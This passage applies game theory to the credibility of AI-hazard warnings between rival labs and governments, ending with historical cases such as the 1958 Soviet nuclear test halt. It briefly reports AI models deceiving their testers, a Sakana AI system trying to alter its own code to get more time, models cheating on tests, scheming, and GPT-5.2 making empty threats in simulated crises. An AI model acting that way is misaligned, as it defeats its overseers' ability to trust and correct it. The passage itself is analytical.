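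The running example works the same way if the warner's tests give only probabilities. Suppose that in 60 percent of cases the tests rule the hazard out, in 20 percent they put its chance at 0.3, and in 20 percent at 0.7. The average is still 0.2. A warner with k = 5 wants a slowdown at 0.3 and at 0.7, but the rival wants one only at 0.7. If the rival acted on exact figures, the warner would report every 0.3 as 0.7. The warner can still say "serious" for both and "not serious" for the rest. A rival that hears "serious" puts the chance at 0.5 and slows. These two-level reports are worth 0.4 to the rival on average, compared with 0.6 for the true figures, so the warner's bias removes a third of the information's value.

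### One warning, two audiences

Amodei published his September essay, so legislators and voters at home can act on its warning as well as the rival. Farrell and Gibbons study a sender who faces two listeners and gets a separate payoff from what each does. For each listener, they calculate how much the sender gains by telling the truth instead of lying in each of two possible states of the world. If the gain from one listener is not negative in either state, the sender can be honest with that listener in private. In public, the gains from the two listeners add up, so a motive to be honest with one can outweigh a motive to lie to the other.

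Suppose the lab with k = 0, which no rival should believe, has legislators who will impose rules that lower its payoff by 5 if they think the hazard is high. The lab would always say "low" if it spoke only to the legislators and "high" if it spoke only to the rival. If it has to make one statement to both, it does best by telling the truth.

The home audience can also keep the rival from believing an honest warning. Suppose a lab with k = 5 would gain 4 from alarm at home whether or not the hazard is real, perhaps through public money or rules that hurt its smaller competitors. The rival could then believe the lab's warning in a closed meeting but not in public.

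| Who hears the warning | Gain from truth when the hazard is low | Gain from truth when the hazard is high | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm at home costs the lab 5 (k = 0)** | | | |
| Rival only | −3 | 13 | No |
| Legislators only | 5 | −5 | No |
| Both together | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| **Alarm at home earns the lab 4 (k = 5)** | | | |
| Rival only | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| Home audience only | −4 | 4 | No |
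| Both together | −2 | 12 | No |

Farrell and Gibbons use the term mutual discipline for cases where a claim is credible only if both audiences hear it, and subversion for cases where a second audience makes an otherwise credible claim hard to believe. American AI warnings contain some of each. The 2023 statement on extinction risk preceded an order that required American developers to share their safety test results, which was a burden on them at home. Amodei's essay asked Washington to keep chips from China, which would benefit an American lab. A reader in Beijing could reasonably discount the essay for this reason and still listen to the same technical claim in private. Farrell and Gibbons make a similar point about treaty negotiations, which they think might turn into empty posturing if every statement were public.

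In their model, a sender with no reason to lie to either listener in private has no reason to lie in public. That holds with two possible states of the world, but McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found cases with three states in which private messages convey information but no public statement is credible. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, by Battaglini and Makarov, gives the theory some laboratory support. Senders in the experiment conveyed more when the incentives allowed an honest equilibrium than when they allowed only an uninformative one, and adding a second audience changed what they told the first.

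### When talk can prevent an arms race

Talk about intentions may work even when talk about facts does not. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) models two states that each decide whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get a payoff of 0. A state that builds pays a cost that only it knows, and gains a small advantage if the other does not build. A state that does not build when the other does suffers a loss larger than any state's cost of building.

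Suppose a state loses 10 if it is left behind, the advantage of building alone is 0.4, and each state's cost of building is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8. The 5 percent of states with a cost below 0.4 will build whatever the other does. The rest would prefer that neither side built. But a state that sees a 5 percent chance of facing such an opponent will build if its own cost is below 0.88, which covers 11 percent of states. If the chance that the other builds is 11 percent, 18 percent of states will build. After eight such steps every state builds, although 95 percent of them would have held back if they could have counted on the other to do the same.

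Baliga and Sjöström then let each side announce "Hawk" or "Dove" before it decides. The announcements can carry information even though every state wants its opponent unarmed and so has a reason to say "Dove". In the equilibrium they find, the states with middling costs, which care most about matching the other side, say "Hawk". Two Hawks hold back, because each has revealed that it isn't the kind that always builds. If a Hawk meets a Dove, both build. The Doves include many states that don't want weapons and a few aggressive ones pretending to be peaceful. With the middling states gone from this group, the peaceful ones can risk trusting each other, and fear stops spreading from one state to the next.

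With the numbers above, their formulas imply that neither side builds in about 44 percent of cases, both build in 32 percent, and one builds alone in 24 percent. Without talk, both would always build. If the advantage of building alone falls to 0.04, neither side builds in about 73 percent of cases, and that share approaches 100 percent as the advantage shrinks towards zero.

Baliga and Sjöström show that any talk that prevents some arms races must also let aggressive states occasionally win the trust of peaceful ones, since aggressive states have no reason to reveal themselves. In 1935, for example, Britain signed a naval agreement that limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of its own, but Germany did not intend to respect it.

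An AI race meets some of Baliga and Sjöström's conditions for talk to help. Falling behind must be worse than racing, and governments seem to believe that it is. Rendall and colleagues think that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. The gain from racing alone must also be small, and this condition fits AI least well. If the winner takes everything, each side wants to race even if its rival has stopped. The contest is then a prisoner's dilemma, and Baliga and Sjöström point out that talk is useless in that case. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the AI race in nearly these terms, as something that may serve each competitor's short-term interest and leave humanity worse off. Roussel and colleagues found a range of beliefs in which each side would pause if it could trust the other, and talk could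 help in that range. Whether talk can help therefore depends largely on whether governments believe that a lead in AI would be decisive.

For a rival to learn anything from an unverifiable warning, states that would race regardless must also be rare, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they are. A state willing to stop would say, as Bessent did, that America can't pause because the Chinese won't, but a state that meant to race anyway could say the same.

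The last condition is that each state's private cost, which only it knows, has nothing to do with the other's. That may be true of domestic politics, but it isn't true of a shared AI hazard, because bad news about the hazard bears on both sides. The messages that help in the model reveal a state's willingness to hold back, whereas a hazard warning is a claim about the world, so the result supports talks about mutual restraint more than warnings of danger. The result also doesn't help when one side is wrongly alarmed about what the other is doing. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make developers more secretive, which would make such false alarms more likely.

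### Evidence, experts and divided governments

Few warnings are completely uncheckable, and a little evidence can change the result a great deal. Suppose a warner with k = 0 has evidence whenever the hazard is high, and can hide this evidence but not fake it. If the hazard is high, it shows the evidence and the rival slows. If it shows nothing, the rival concludes the hazard is low. Both sides recover the full 2.6 and 1.2. Sobel describes the general version, in which every sender wants the strongest possible response. The sender with the strongest evidence reveals it, the next strongest then has reason to do the same, and so on, until the receiver can infer what even a silent sender knows.

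This reasoning fails if the rival can't tell why the warner offers no evidence. A lab may withhold proof because releasing it would expose its newest model, and a rival that took the missing evidence to mean there was no hazard would be wrong. Warnings are also easier to support with evidence than reassurances. In Sobel's example, a pianist can show that she plays at least at a certain level but not that she can play no better, since she might be holding back. Similarly, a lab can show that a model attacked a computer, but a model's good behaviour in tests doesn't show that it never would.

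Most real warnings fall between proof and bare assertion. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes theories in which senders can withhold information but not lie from theories of cheap talk. Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, lets the sender use both cheap talk and a second channel where misreporting carries a penalty. As that penalty shrinks, the outcome comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk. In the running example, a false alarm earns the warner 3, so the expected penalty for a doctored technical report must exceed 3 to deter it. If the rival's engineers would expose the report half the time, the penalty for exposure must exceed 6.

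A rival with its own experts depends less on the warner. Suppose its tests catch a high hazard 80 percent of the time and wrongly report one in 10 percent of safe cases. In a hundred cases, 20 of them dangerous, the tests flag 16 dangerous cases and 8 safe ones. After a flag, the chance of high hazard is 16 in 24, or about 0.67, well above 0.4, so the rival slows. Its experts are worth 0.64 to it on average, about half of what credible warnings would be worth. In the other four dangerous cases the rival races into the hazard, and a warner that always says "high" can't help it identify them.

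The rival's experts can also affect what the warner reveals. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosing evidence is costly, a receiver can be worse off with more senders or better outside information, because each sender has less reason to disclose if the receiver is likely to learn the facts elsewhere. They also show that when two people disagree, each expects a more informative experiment to bring the other closer, on average, to his own starting view. A sincerely worried lab should therefore want its rival to run informative tests.

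The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, which Baliga and Sjöström concede is a simplification. They note that extremists on both sides may dislike negotiations that reduce tension, and may stir up trouble to frighten the other country's leader into arming. In the running example, a safety regulator that would lose only 1 by slowing would want to slow at any chance above 0.1, so it already wants to at the current estimate of 0.2. A defence ministry that would lose 8 would want to slow only above 0.8. The rival's threshold of 0.4 then reflects the balance of power between them. A foreign warning that changes nobody's estimate may still shift that balance, either by giving the regulator a reason to reopen the argument or by letting the ministry call caution a foreign scheme. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that key figures in both the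 United States and China have acknowledged concerns about AI and global security, so some officials may support a warning that their government officially rejects.

People at the warning lab can also have different interests from the lab itself. Suppose a safety researcher there gains nothing from the lab's market position, would suffer a personal loss of 1 if the rival slowed, and fears the hazard as much as anyone. By the payoff rule, she would end up 1 worse off if the rival slowed in response to a false alarm and 9 better off if it slowed in response to a true one. A scientist at the rival lab could therefore believe her where he should ignore her employer, as long as her managers don't decide which findings she may share.

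## How suspicion and false alarms weaken true warnings

In the calculations so far, the rival knows the warner's incentives. In practice, the rival has to guess them, partly from whether the hazards the warner described in the past occurred. If they did not, or if the warner seems likely to benefit from causing alarm, the rival may ignore a true warning.

### Three kinds of crying wolf

People use "crying wolf" for three different problems. A warner can have warned of dangers that turned out not to exist. It can have a suspect motive, even though none of its warnings has proved false. Or its audience can be tired of alarms and pay little attention to any of them, including accurate ones from people with nothing to gain.

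Writing for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) says in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that AI executives have predicted mass job losses, loss of control and unimaginable risks for years, and that none of it has happened. He adds other failed predictions from the technology industry, such as Bill Gates's claim in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years. Gates was not warning of a hazard, so his mistake is weak evidence about the reliability of an AI lab's safety tests.

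A long-range forecast is also hard to prove false. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within about a decade at 10 percent. If somebody had made that forecast in 2023, with the risk spread evenly over ten years, the chance of surviving to 2026 would have been about 97 percent, so three quiet years barely count against it. Jones has a stronger point when he complains that journalists repeat such round numbers without asking for evidence. But he also says that there is no evidence of AI improving itself, and Axios had reported a month earlier that AI was beginning to speed up its own development. One of its examples was OpenAI's announcement that it had built an "automated research intern", which is the company's own claim but one that outsiders could investigate.

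Other critics suspect the warners' motives without claiming that any warning was false. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings can also advertise the technology's extraordinary power. VICE's *Why One of AI’s Biggest CEOs Is Suddenly Asking the Industry* cites the investor Michael Burry, who thinks a slowdown could strengthen the biggest companies by making it harder for smaller ones to catch up. VICE's writer leans towards seeing the alarm as theatrical, but concedes that some or all of it may be true and that outsiders can't easily tell.

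Fatigue is harder to find in the AI debate. Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already published a book about the danger in 2014 and that the physicist Stephen Hawking had spoken of it regularly. Yet after twelve years of similar warnings, Coxon's posts still set off a frenzied public debate. Prospect suggests that they may have been the last straw for people already uneasy about AI.

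### The cost of one false alarm

In the running example, the rival puts the chance of a high hazard at 0.2 and slows only if a warning lifts its estimate above 0.4. Let q be the rival's probability that the warner is sincere. A sincere warner always warns when the hazard is high, and warns by mistake one time in ten when it is low. A tactical warner warns whether the hazard is high or low.

Suppose that q is 0.8. In 1,000 cases, the hazard is high in 200, and the rival hears a warning in all of them. The hazard is low in the other 800. The warner is sincere in 640 of these and raises 64 false alarms. It is tactical in the other 160 and raises a false alarm in every one. The rival therefore hears 424 warnings, of which 200 are true. A warning raises its estimate of the probability that the hazard is high to 200/424, or about 0.47, and it slows.

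For any value of q, the rival's estimate after a warning is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.9q))

This is above 0.4 only if q is at least about 0.69. If q is 0.5, a warning raises the estimate to only 0.31, and the rival keeps racing even if the warner has never raised a false alarm, so a suspect motive alone can defeat a true warning.

Suppose that q is 0.8 and the rival learns that a warning was false. When there is no hazard, a sincere warner still gives a warning one time in ten and a tactical one does so every time, so q falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.2), or 0.29. The next warning raises the rival's estimate of the probability of a hazard only to 0.25. For the rival to heed a warning after one false alarm, q would have had to start at about 0.96.

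| What the rival has seen | q | Estimate after the next warning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.8 | 0.47 | Slows |
| One false warning | 0.29 | 0.25 | Races |
| Two false warnings | 0.04 | 0.21 | Races |
| One false warning, then one that proved true | 0.29 | 0.25 | Races |
| One false warning, then silence when the hazard was low | 1 | 0.71 | Slows |

A lab suspected of issuing warnings just to slow a rival can regain trust by reporting when it finds no hazard, because a lab that always warns would never do so. A warning that proves true doesn't restore trust, since a sincere lab and an insincere one would both have issued it. A lab that wants its warnings believed should therefore also publish its reassuring results, including those that help a competitor.

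A false alarm does more damage to the credibility of a warner known for accuracy. If sincere warners erred only one time in a hundred, a first warning would raise the rival's estimate to 0.55 instead of 0.47, but one false alarm would cut q from 0.8 to 0.04, because the rival would find it hard to believe that so careful a warner had made an honest mistake. The calculation fixes the error rate, so it leaves out the possibility that a real rival might decide the warner was honest but had poor tests. Better tests could answer that doubt, but they would do little for a warner whose honesty was in question.

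### When one warner's mistake discredits another

The calculation counts a false alarm against the warner that raised it, but an audience may instead count it against all warnings on the subject. *The Lemoine Effect* is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI-risk campaigners Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It is named after Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. It argues that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI first, and too early, so that other people rightly dismiss it and have learned not to take it seriously by the time better technology makes the concern reasonable.

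The running example shows how this can happen even if every warner is sincere. Suppose five sincere labs independently test for the same hazard, and each has a one-in-ten chance of reporting a low hazard as high. If the hazard is low, the chance that at least one lab raises a false alarm is 41 percent. A rival that hears only that somebody has raised an alarm should put the chance of high hazard at 0.38 and keep racing, although an alarm from a single sincere lab would have raised its estimate to 0.71. The rival can resolve this by asking the other four labs. In this example a sincere lab never misses a high hazard, so if even one lab had raised no alarm, the rival would know the hazard was low.

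The supplement lists several incidents as evidence that the world already ignores such signs: Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses, models from OpenAI and Anthropic deceived the researchers testing them, and a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI tried to change its own code to give itself more time. It says, though, that these were small incidents in weak systems, and that nobody knows whether the models were actually being deceptive or only role-playing. The response to Coxon suggests that the effect is not permanent, since the public took up an alarm it had heard many times before, but a government that has decided to race may be harder to persuade.

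### Building credibility and spending it

Someone who issues warnings for tactical advantage is easy to expose if they always warn, so a clever one would not. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies how far to trust somebody whose motives are uncertain. People earn trust by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, so even a person with bad motives can benefit from being reliable for a time. Sobel also describes when such a person benefits from exploiting that reputation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise the usual pattern in this research as early trust-building followed by exploitation, which destroys the trust.

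Suppose the rival faces two decisions about unrelated hazards, and a successful false alarm is worth 1 to the tactical warner at the first decision and 3 at the second. If tactical warners always raised a false alarm at the first decision, the rival would catch them and ignore them at the second. If they never did, the rival would treat every early false alarm as an honest mistake, and a tactical warner could safely raise one. Tactical warners therefore settle on a false-alarm rate of about 18 percent, at which a false alarm leaves q at exactly the 0.69 the rival requires. Sincere warners have a rate of 10 percent, so the two types look much alike at the first decision. At the second decision, the tactical warner no longer needs its reputation, so it warns whether or not it has found a hazard.

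A lab could publish accurate safety findings for years and then exaggerate once, when delaying its rival would be most valuable, so a good record on minor matters is weak evidence about a warning that could decide the race. Sobel argues that long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts partly because reputations are valuable. That reason weakens if the parties think their relationship is about to end. A government that expects the AI race to have a single winner within a few years has little reason to protect its credibility for afterwards, and its rival has little reason to rely on that credibility.

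Silence can also be a tactic. Bils and colleagues model a spy who may have secret information about a target but at first does not use it, so that the target thinks the spy knows nothing and acts more openly. Likewise, a rival should not assume that a quiet competitor is honest unless the competitor gave up something by staying quiet.

### Honest warners who understate

In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) examines how suspicion affects an honest adviser. One of his examples is a Cold War foreign policy analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but was not soft on communism. If she gave her view on Cuba, officials might decide that she was a communist sympathiser and discount her advice on other subjects. She might therefore hide her opinion purely so that her later advice would do some good.

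In Morris's model, an adviser gets a usually accurate signal about whether the state of the world is 0 or 1, then sends a message to a decision maker. A good adviser shares the decision maker's preferences, while a biased one always wants the highest possible response. After the decision, the true state becomes public, the decision maker revises his opinion of the adviser, and the two face a second, unrelated decision. If 1 stands for "dangerous" and 0 for "safe", the biased adviser is a tactical warner.

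At the second decision, neither the good adviser nor the biased one has a reputation to protect, so the good one tells the truth and the biased one says "dangerous". At the first decision, the biased adviser must still say "dangerous" more often than the good one. Otherwise a warning would not hurt its reputation, and it would warn every time. So saying "dangerous" lowers an adviser's reputation and saying "safe" raises it, even if the danger turns out to be real.

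Suppose that signals are right three times in four, biased advisers always warn, and the decision maker thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the adviser is good. By Morris's formulas, that probability falls to 0.5 after a warning that proves false and to 0.75 after one that proves true. It rises to 1 if the adviser says "safe". A true warning did not lower trust in the running example because sincere warners there never missed a real hazard. Here, a good adviser misses one real hazard in four and a biased one misses none, so a true warning is slight evidence of bias.

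A correct warning does little damage in this case, and the temptation to hide the danger is also small. With these numbers, a good adviser who sees danger does better to say so unless the second decision matters about 34 times as much as the first. Morris notes that concern for reputation keeps advisers from speaking up only when the current decision is relatively unimportant. In AI, though, the ratio could easily exceed 34. A lab that catches its model cheating on a test might play the finding down to save its credibility for a warning about loss of control, which it thinks would be thousands of times worse. Its rival would then miss the minor warnings that could have helped it learn how far to trust the lab.

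Holding back warnings can also defeat its own purpose. If good advisers seldom warn, most warnings come from biased advisers, so the decision maker gives warnings less weight. Good advisers then have even less reason to warn of a real danger, since a warning would hardly change the decision. When the second decision matters enough, advice before the first becomes babbling, from which the decision maker learns nothing about the danger or the adviser.

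Three of Morris's assumptions matter for a contest between rivals. The adviser's information must be a judgment she can never prove, because if she could later show what she had seen, telling the truth would protect her reputation. The decision maker must also suspect bias in only one direction. If he thought the adviser might be either an alarmist or a promoter, a good adviser who could say only "safe" or "dangerous" would have no reason to lie. AI labs partly face this two-sided suspicion, since critics accuse them both of exaggerating hazards and of hiding them to protect their products. Finally, the good adviser shares all the decision maker's aims, which no competitor does.

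Tracking a warner's record has drawbacks as well as benefits for a rival. Morris finds that tracking advisers' records makes biased advisers lie less and helps the decision maker identify them, but can also make good advisers lie, and that any of these three effects can outweigh the others.

### Why a heeded warning may leave no proof

When a rival ignores a false warning, no harm follows and the warner is visibly wrong, but heeding a true warning prevents the harm that would have shown the warner was right. For example, a lab that drops a dangerous training method never sees what the method would have produced.

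In the running example, a rival with q at 0.8 slows after every warning, so it never learns which 200 of the 424 warnings were true. It loses 4 each time and sees no disaster. It still learns about the warner, because a tactical warner warns in every case, while a sincere one warns in only 28 percent of cases (all those with a high hazard and a tenth of the rest). A single warning that nobody confirms or refutes therefore lowers q from 0.8 to 0.53. The next warning, about a new hazard, raises the rival's estimate of the chance that the hazard is high to only 0.32, so the rival races.

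A sincere warner can therefore be right, be heeded, and still lose credibility. Proof that the first warning was true would have returned q to 0.8. A rival that took the absence of a disaster as proof that the warning was false would make a worse mistake and cut q to 0.29.

The public record of warnings is lopsided because events usually test only the warnings that were ignored. An ignored warning that proves true may mean disaster for both sides, so the evidence that can accumulate without great harm consists of false alarms. Jones's list of predictions that never came to pass would look the same whether the hazards were imaginary, still lay in the future, or had prompted precautions that worked.

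*Diagnostic tool or screening programme?* describes a similar problem in testing people without symptoms for COVID-19. It argues that healthy people who have to isolate while infections are rare may stop complying, and may still not comply when infections are common. It recommends telling people that they might be uninfected and might have to isolate again. A lab could do the same by giving its rival a probability and saying in advance that a slowdown will most likely reveal nothing wrong. If the lab gave a probability of 0.5 and nothing happened, its record would suffer less than if it had claimed to be certain.

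A rival can also use the slowdown to look for proof of the hazard. During the Manhattan Project, physicists could settle Teller's warning that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere by calculation. Current tests of AI systems are much less conclusive.

### Two labs with private alarms

A lab may also believe a warning and still not act on it. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two labs that decide whether to share their evidence and whether to take on a costly safety project. Because they fear losing their place in the race, the labs set too high a risk threshold for acting, so even a compelling warning does not lead them to act together. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system stays as it was after the conditions that produced its behaviour have changed.

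In the running example, suppose the rival expects to lose a further 3 if it slows and the warner does not. Its threshold for slowing then rises from 0.4 to 0.7. If it is 95 percent sure that the warning lab is sincere, the warning raises its estimate only to 0.63, so it keeps racing. It would slow only if it were about 99 percent sure. The warner could bring the threshold back down by slowing too, which would do more than any improvement in its reputation.

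The five-lab arithmetic also suggests why, in the same model, sharing only the most alarming findings weakens trust. Suppose a single lab runs five independent tests, each of which would wrongly flag a low hazard one time in ten. If the rival sees one alarming test and knows that it was the only one, its estimate rises to 0.71. If it suspects that the lab ran five and is showing only an alarming one, its estimate rises only to 0.38, even though the test is genuine in both cases. A sincere lab that tries to persuade its rival by showing only its most frightening result may therefore be less persuasive than if it showed all five.

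The paper also uses its model to judge how easily labs could manipulate current warning systems, and offers a simplified procedure for scoring warnings. The procedure builds on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. An agreed scoring method would make it harder for a lab to exaggerate what a result means, though the lab could still leave results out.

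*Racing to Ruin* shows how a different kind of distrust can lead to a race, when firms doubt their rival's rationality rather than the honesty of its warnings. If firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At a middling level of trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, and at a high level, two rational firms will almost certainly not race forever. Being able to see quickly whether a rival has stopped does not always help, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Together, the two papers suggest that a warner must convince its rival that the hazard exists, that the warner reported its evidence fairly, and that the warner would itself stop if the danger were real.

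### Experiments on false alarms

The literature review in *Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea* says that frequent false alarms lead to warning fatigue and make a government less credible. It divides the response to an alert into two parts. Accepting the alert means receiving, understanding and believing it, and assessing the risk includes deciding whether it applies to oneself and what to do. This division is also useful for AI warnings, because fatigue can stop a rival from taking in a warning and suspicion can stop it from believing one, while fear of losing position affects its later decision about what to do.

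Experiments with drivers show that a single false alarm can weaken the response to later warnings. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers received alerts that an emergency vehicle was approaching. Drivers whose first two alerts were true moved over more quickly at the third than drivers who had already received a false one. Two false alarms did not slow drivers measurably more than one. The response did not depend on the driver's experience or on whether the alert was visual or auditory.

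The running example shows a similar pattern. One false warning lowers the rival's estimate after the next alarm from 0.47 to 0.25, and a second lowers it only to 0.21. The similarity is suggestive at best, because the drivers were judging a device's accuracy and had no reason to suspect deception.

*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* compared different kinds of error in a laboratory. In one experiment, warning sounds helped people detect road hazards about 400 milliseconds sooner, even though some were badly timed and the warnings were only 80 percent reliable. In the other, the errors included false alarms, and the warnings did not help, even when they were 80 percent reliable. The experiments also differed in how common the hazards were, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference.

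The difference between a mistimed warning and a false one matters in AI because a forecast may be right about the danger but wrong about the date. A driver who gets a warning learns within seconds whether it was mistimed or false, but a government warned in 2026 of a danger expected within a year, and which had seen no sign of it by 2028, could not tell whether the danger was late or imaginary.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) comes closer to a contest between rivals, although its players were AI models acting as hostile states in simulated nuclear crises. Of their 285 explicit conditional threats, 77 (27 percent) led the opponent to back down on the next turn. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made 241 threats and often failed to carry them out, and its opponents learned to discount its signals. Anthropic's Claude made 34 and usually escalated after a warning, and its opponents learned to take it seriously.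 Yet in the short run their threats worked about equally often, 27 percent of the time for GPT-5.2 and 29 percent for Claude.

In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 escalated aggressively and beat Claude in all three of their matches. It often made empty threats in other games, but that record was a poor guide to how it would act when time was short. A rival could likewise be wrong to dismiss a warning because of the sender's record, if that record comes from occasions when less was at stake. However, GPT-5.2 was making threats, not warning of a shared hazard, and the behaviour of language models in a game is weak evidence about governments.

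None of these experiments tests suspicion of a competitor's motive. No competitor benefits when a driver responds to a car alert by pulling over, and the driver can usually check the alert by looking in the mirror. A government has more time than a driver and can have its own experts check a rival's claim, so it may recover from a false alarm more easily. But it also has more reason to suspect deception, and some of its officials may want to remember a rival's mistakes. The experiments support the idea that a few false alarms can weaken the response to later warnings, but they cannot show how large the effect would be between Washington and Beijing, or between two labs.

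## Earlier warnings that rivals took for tactics

Past disputes between governments are better evidence of how suspicion works between rivals than driving experiments are. In disputes over nuclear fallout, the ozone layer and the climate, one side accused another of raising an alarm for its own advantage. Scientists have since learned much more about all three hazards.

### The Soviet test halt of 1958

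In the 1950s, open-air nuclear tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain scattered radioactive debris, called fallout, around the world. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that his country would stop testing. Four days later Khrushchev wrote to President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asking them to stop as well. According to *End of Nuclear Tests* (1958), a wire report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, he wrote that "we cannot allow the health of the people to be harmed irreparably". He added that if the other powers went on testing, the Soviet Union would consider itself free to resume.

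The timing favoured Moscow. The Soviet Union had just finished its most extensive test series yet, according to a chronology published by the human rights organisation ICAAD. The CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin*, a daily digest for the president and senior officials, reported on 29 March 1958 that radioactive debris collected near Japan came from a Soviet explosion on 13 March. The next American series was about to begin. If everyone had stopped testing at the end of March, Soviet designers would have had new results to study and the Americans would have had to forgo theirs. In the payoff rule, G was large, and k was close to zero until the Soviet designers needed another series.

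The Eisenhower administration responded within an hour to Gromyko's announcement that the Soviet Union would halt nuclear tests. Papers Past's *World Reactions To Soviet A-Bomb Move* reports that the administration called the halt a propaganda manoeuvre and warned that Moscow could secretly break its promise at any time. CIA analysts wrote the next day that Gromyko had timed the announcement to embarrass the United States, and they thought Moscow also wanted to weaken American demands for inspection. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, found it "peculiar" that the Soviet Union should renounce testing straight after a series "of unprecedented intensity". He also wrote that American tests "cannot appreciably affect human health" and recalled a 1957 declaration with Britain that promised to keep worldwide radiation to a small fraction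 of hazardous levels.

According to The Press' *Nuclear Test Ban* (1958), Secretary of State John Foster Dulles disclosed that the White House had discussed announcing an American halt to nuclear tests first, but had decided not to do so merely for propaganda.

The best-known Soviet estimate of the danger from fallout began as a propaganda assignment. In 1957 Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb program, asked the weapons designer Andrei Sakharov to write an article denouncing an American plan for a "clean bomb" that would leave less radioactive debris. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Sakharov treated the request as a serious scientific question. Any nuclear explosion, clean or not, releases neutrons that turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14, which has a half-life of 5,700 years and enters living tissue. Sakharov estimated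 how much carbon-14 each megaton of explosive power would produce, the dose people would receive over generations as it decayed, and how much illness that dose would cause. He calculated about 6,600 victims per megaton over thousands of years.

Sakharov's figure has held up well. *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (von Hippel 2022) applies it to the 440 megatons that all countries exploded in the atmosphere up to 1980, and gets about 3 million serious cases. Current estimates of dose and risk give between 1.3 million and 5.2 million. Sakharov overestimated the future population and underestimated the risk of cancer, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. All these figures assume that risk is proportional to dose and that no dose is safe. Health statistics cannot reveal the victims, because other causes produce far more cases of the same diseases. Eisenhower's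 claim about human health was therefore about right if he meant the risk to any one person, but badly wrong if he meant the total harm.

Khrushchev's later conduct suggests that public health was not his main reason for the halt. Between 1958 and 1962 the Soviet Union exploded 236 megatons, against 77 for the United States, Britain and France together. When Sakharov argued that some of the tests planned for that period were unnecessary, Khrushchev replied, by Sakharov's account, that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to such people. He may have believed in the hazard and thought that deterring the Americans mattered more. Even if his motives were purely tactical, he was warning about a real hazard.

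The Americans changed course even though they distrusted Moscow's motives. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume III*, a State Department account of the period, records that Dulles still regarded the halt as propaganda but argued that the United States had to respond or it would stand alone "as a militaristic nation in world opinion without friends and allies". The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission objected that the Soviet Union could cheat. Eisenhower had suggested in his letter that technicians from both sides work out what controls a ban would need. Experts from the two blocs met in Geneva that summer and concluded that effective supervision was technically possible. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1958), Eisenhower called this conclusion especially important because the Soviet experts agreed with it.

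American underground tests that autumn showed that part of the joint finding was wrong. The proposed network could reliably detect underground explosions only of about 20 kilotons or more, not 5. Dulles saw almost no chance that Moscow would accept enough controls. Although the Americans had accused the Soviet Union of using a safety issue for propaganda, he wanted to do something similar by keeping the new data private and letting the Soviet Union take the blame when the talks failed.

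Dulles also thought that Moscow's incentives had changed. Time magazine reported that he passed on some Western experts' theory that Moscow had lost interest in a halt because the Geneva discussions had shown Soviet scientists they were well behind. That would fit the payoff rule, because a halt preserves the leader's advantage. In August 1961, after neither side had tested for two full years, the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming tests.

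The 1963 treaty avoided the problem of inspection. Atmospheric tests release debris that other countries can collect, as the Americans had done near Japan, so a government can check a ban on them without sending inspectors abroad. The dispute was over underground tests, which the treaty left out. Sakharov urged the Soviet leadership to accept this compromise. Viktor Adamskii recalled in *Dear Mr. Krushchev* that Sakharov's colleagues at Arzamas-16, the weapons laboratory, who were worried about fallout, did the same. Von Hippel also attributes the treaty to worldwide protests over fallout and the shock of the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962.

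### China and the partial test ban

On 25 July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Their treaty invited every other country to do the same. The three powers gave up relatively little, since they had already exploded 409 megatons in the atmosphere and could go on testing underground. A country without a bomb that joined would give up the easiest way to test one. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that American officials worried about the spread of nuclear weapons when they shaped their position on testing.

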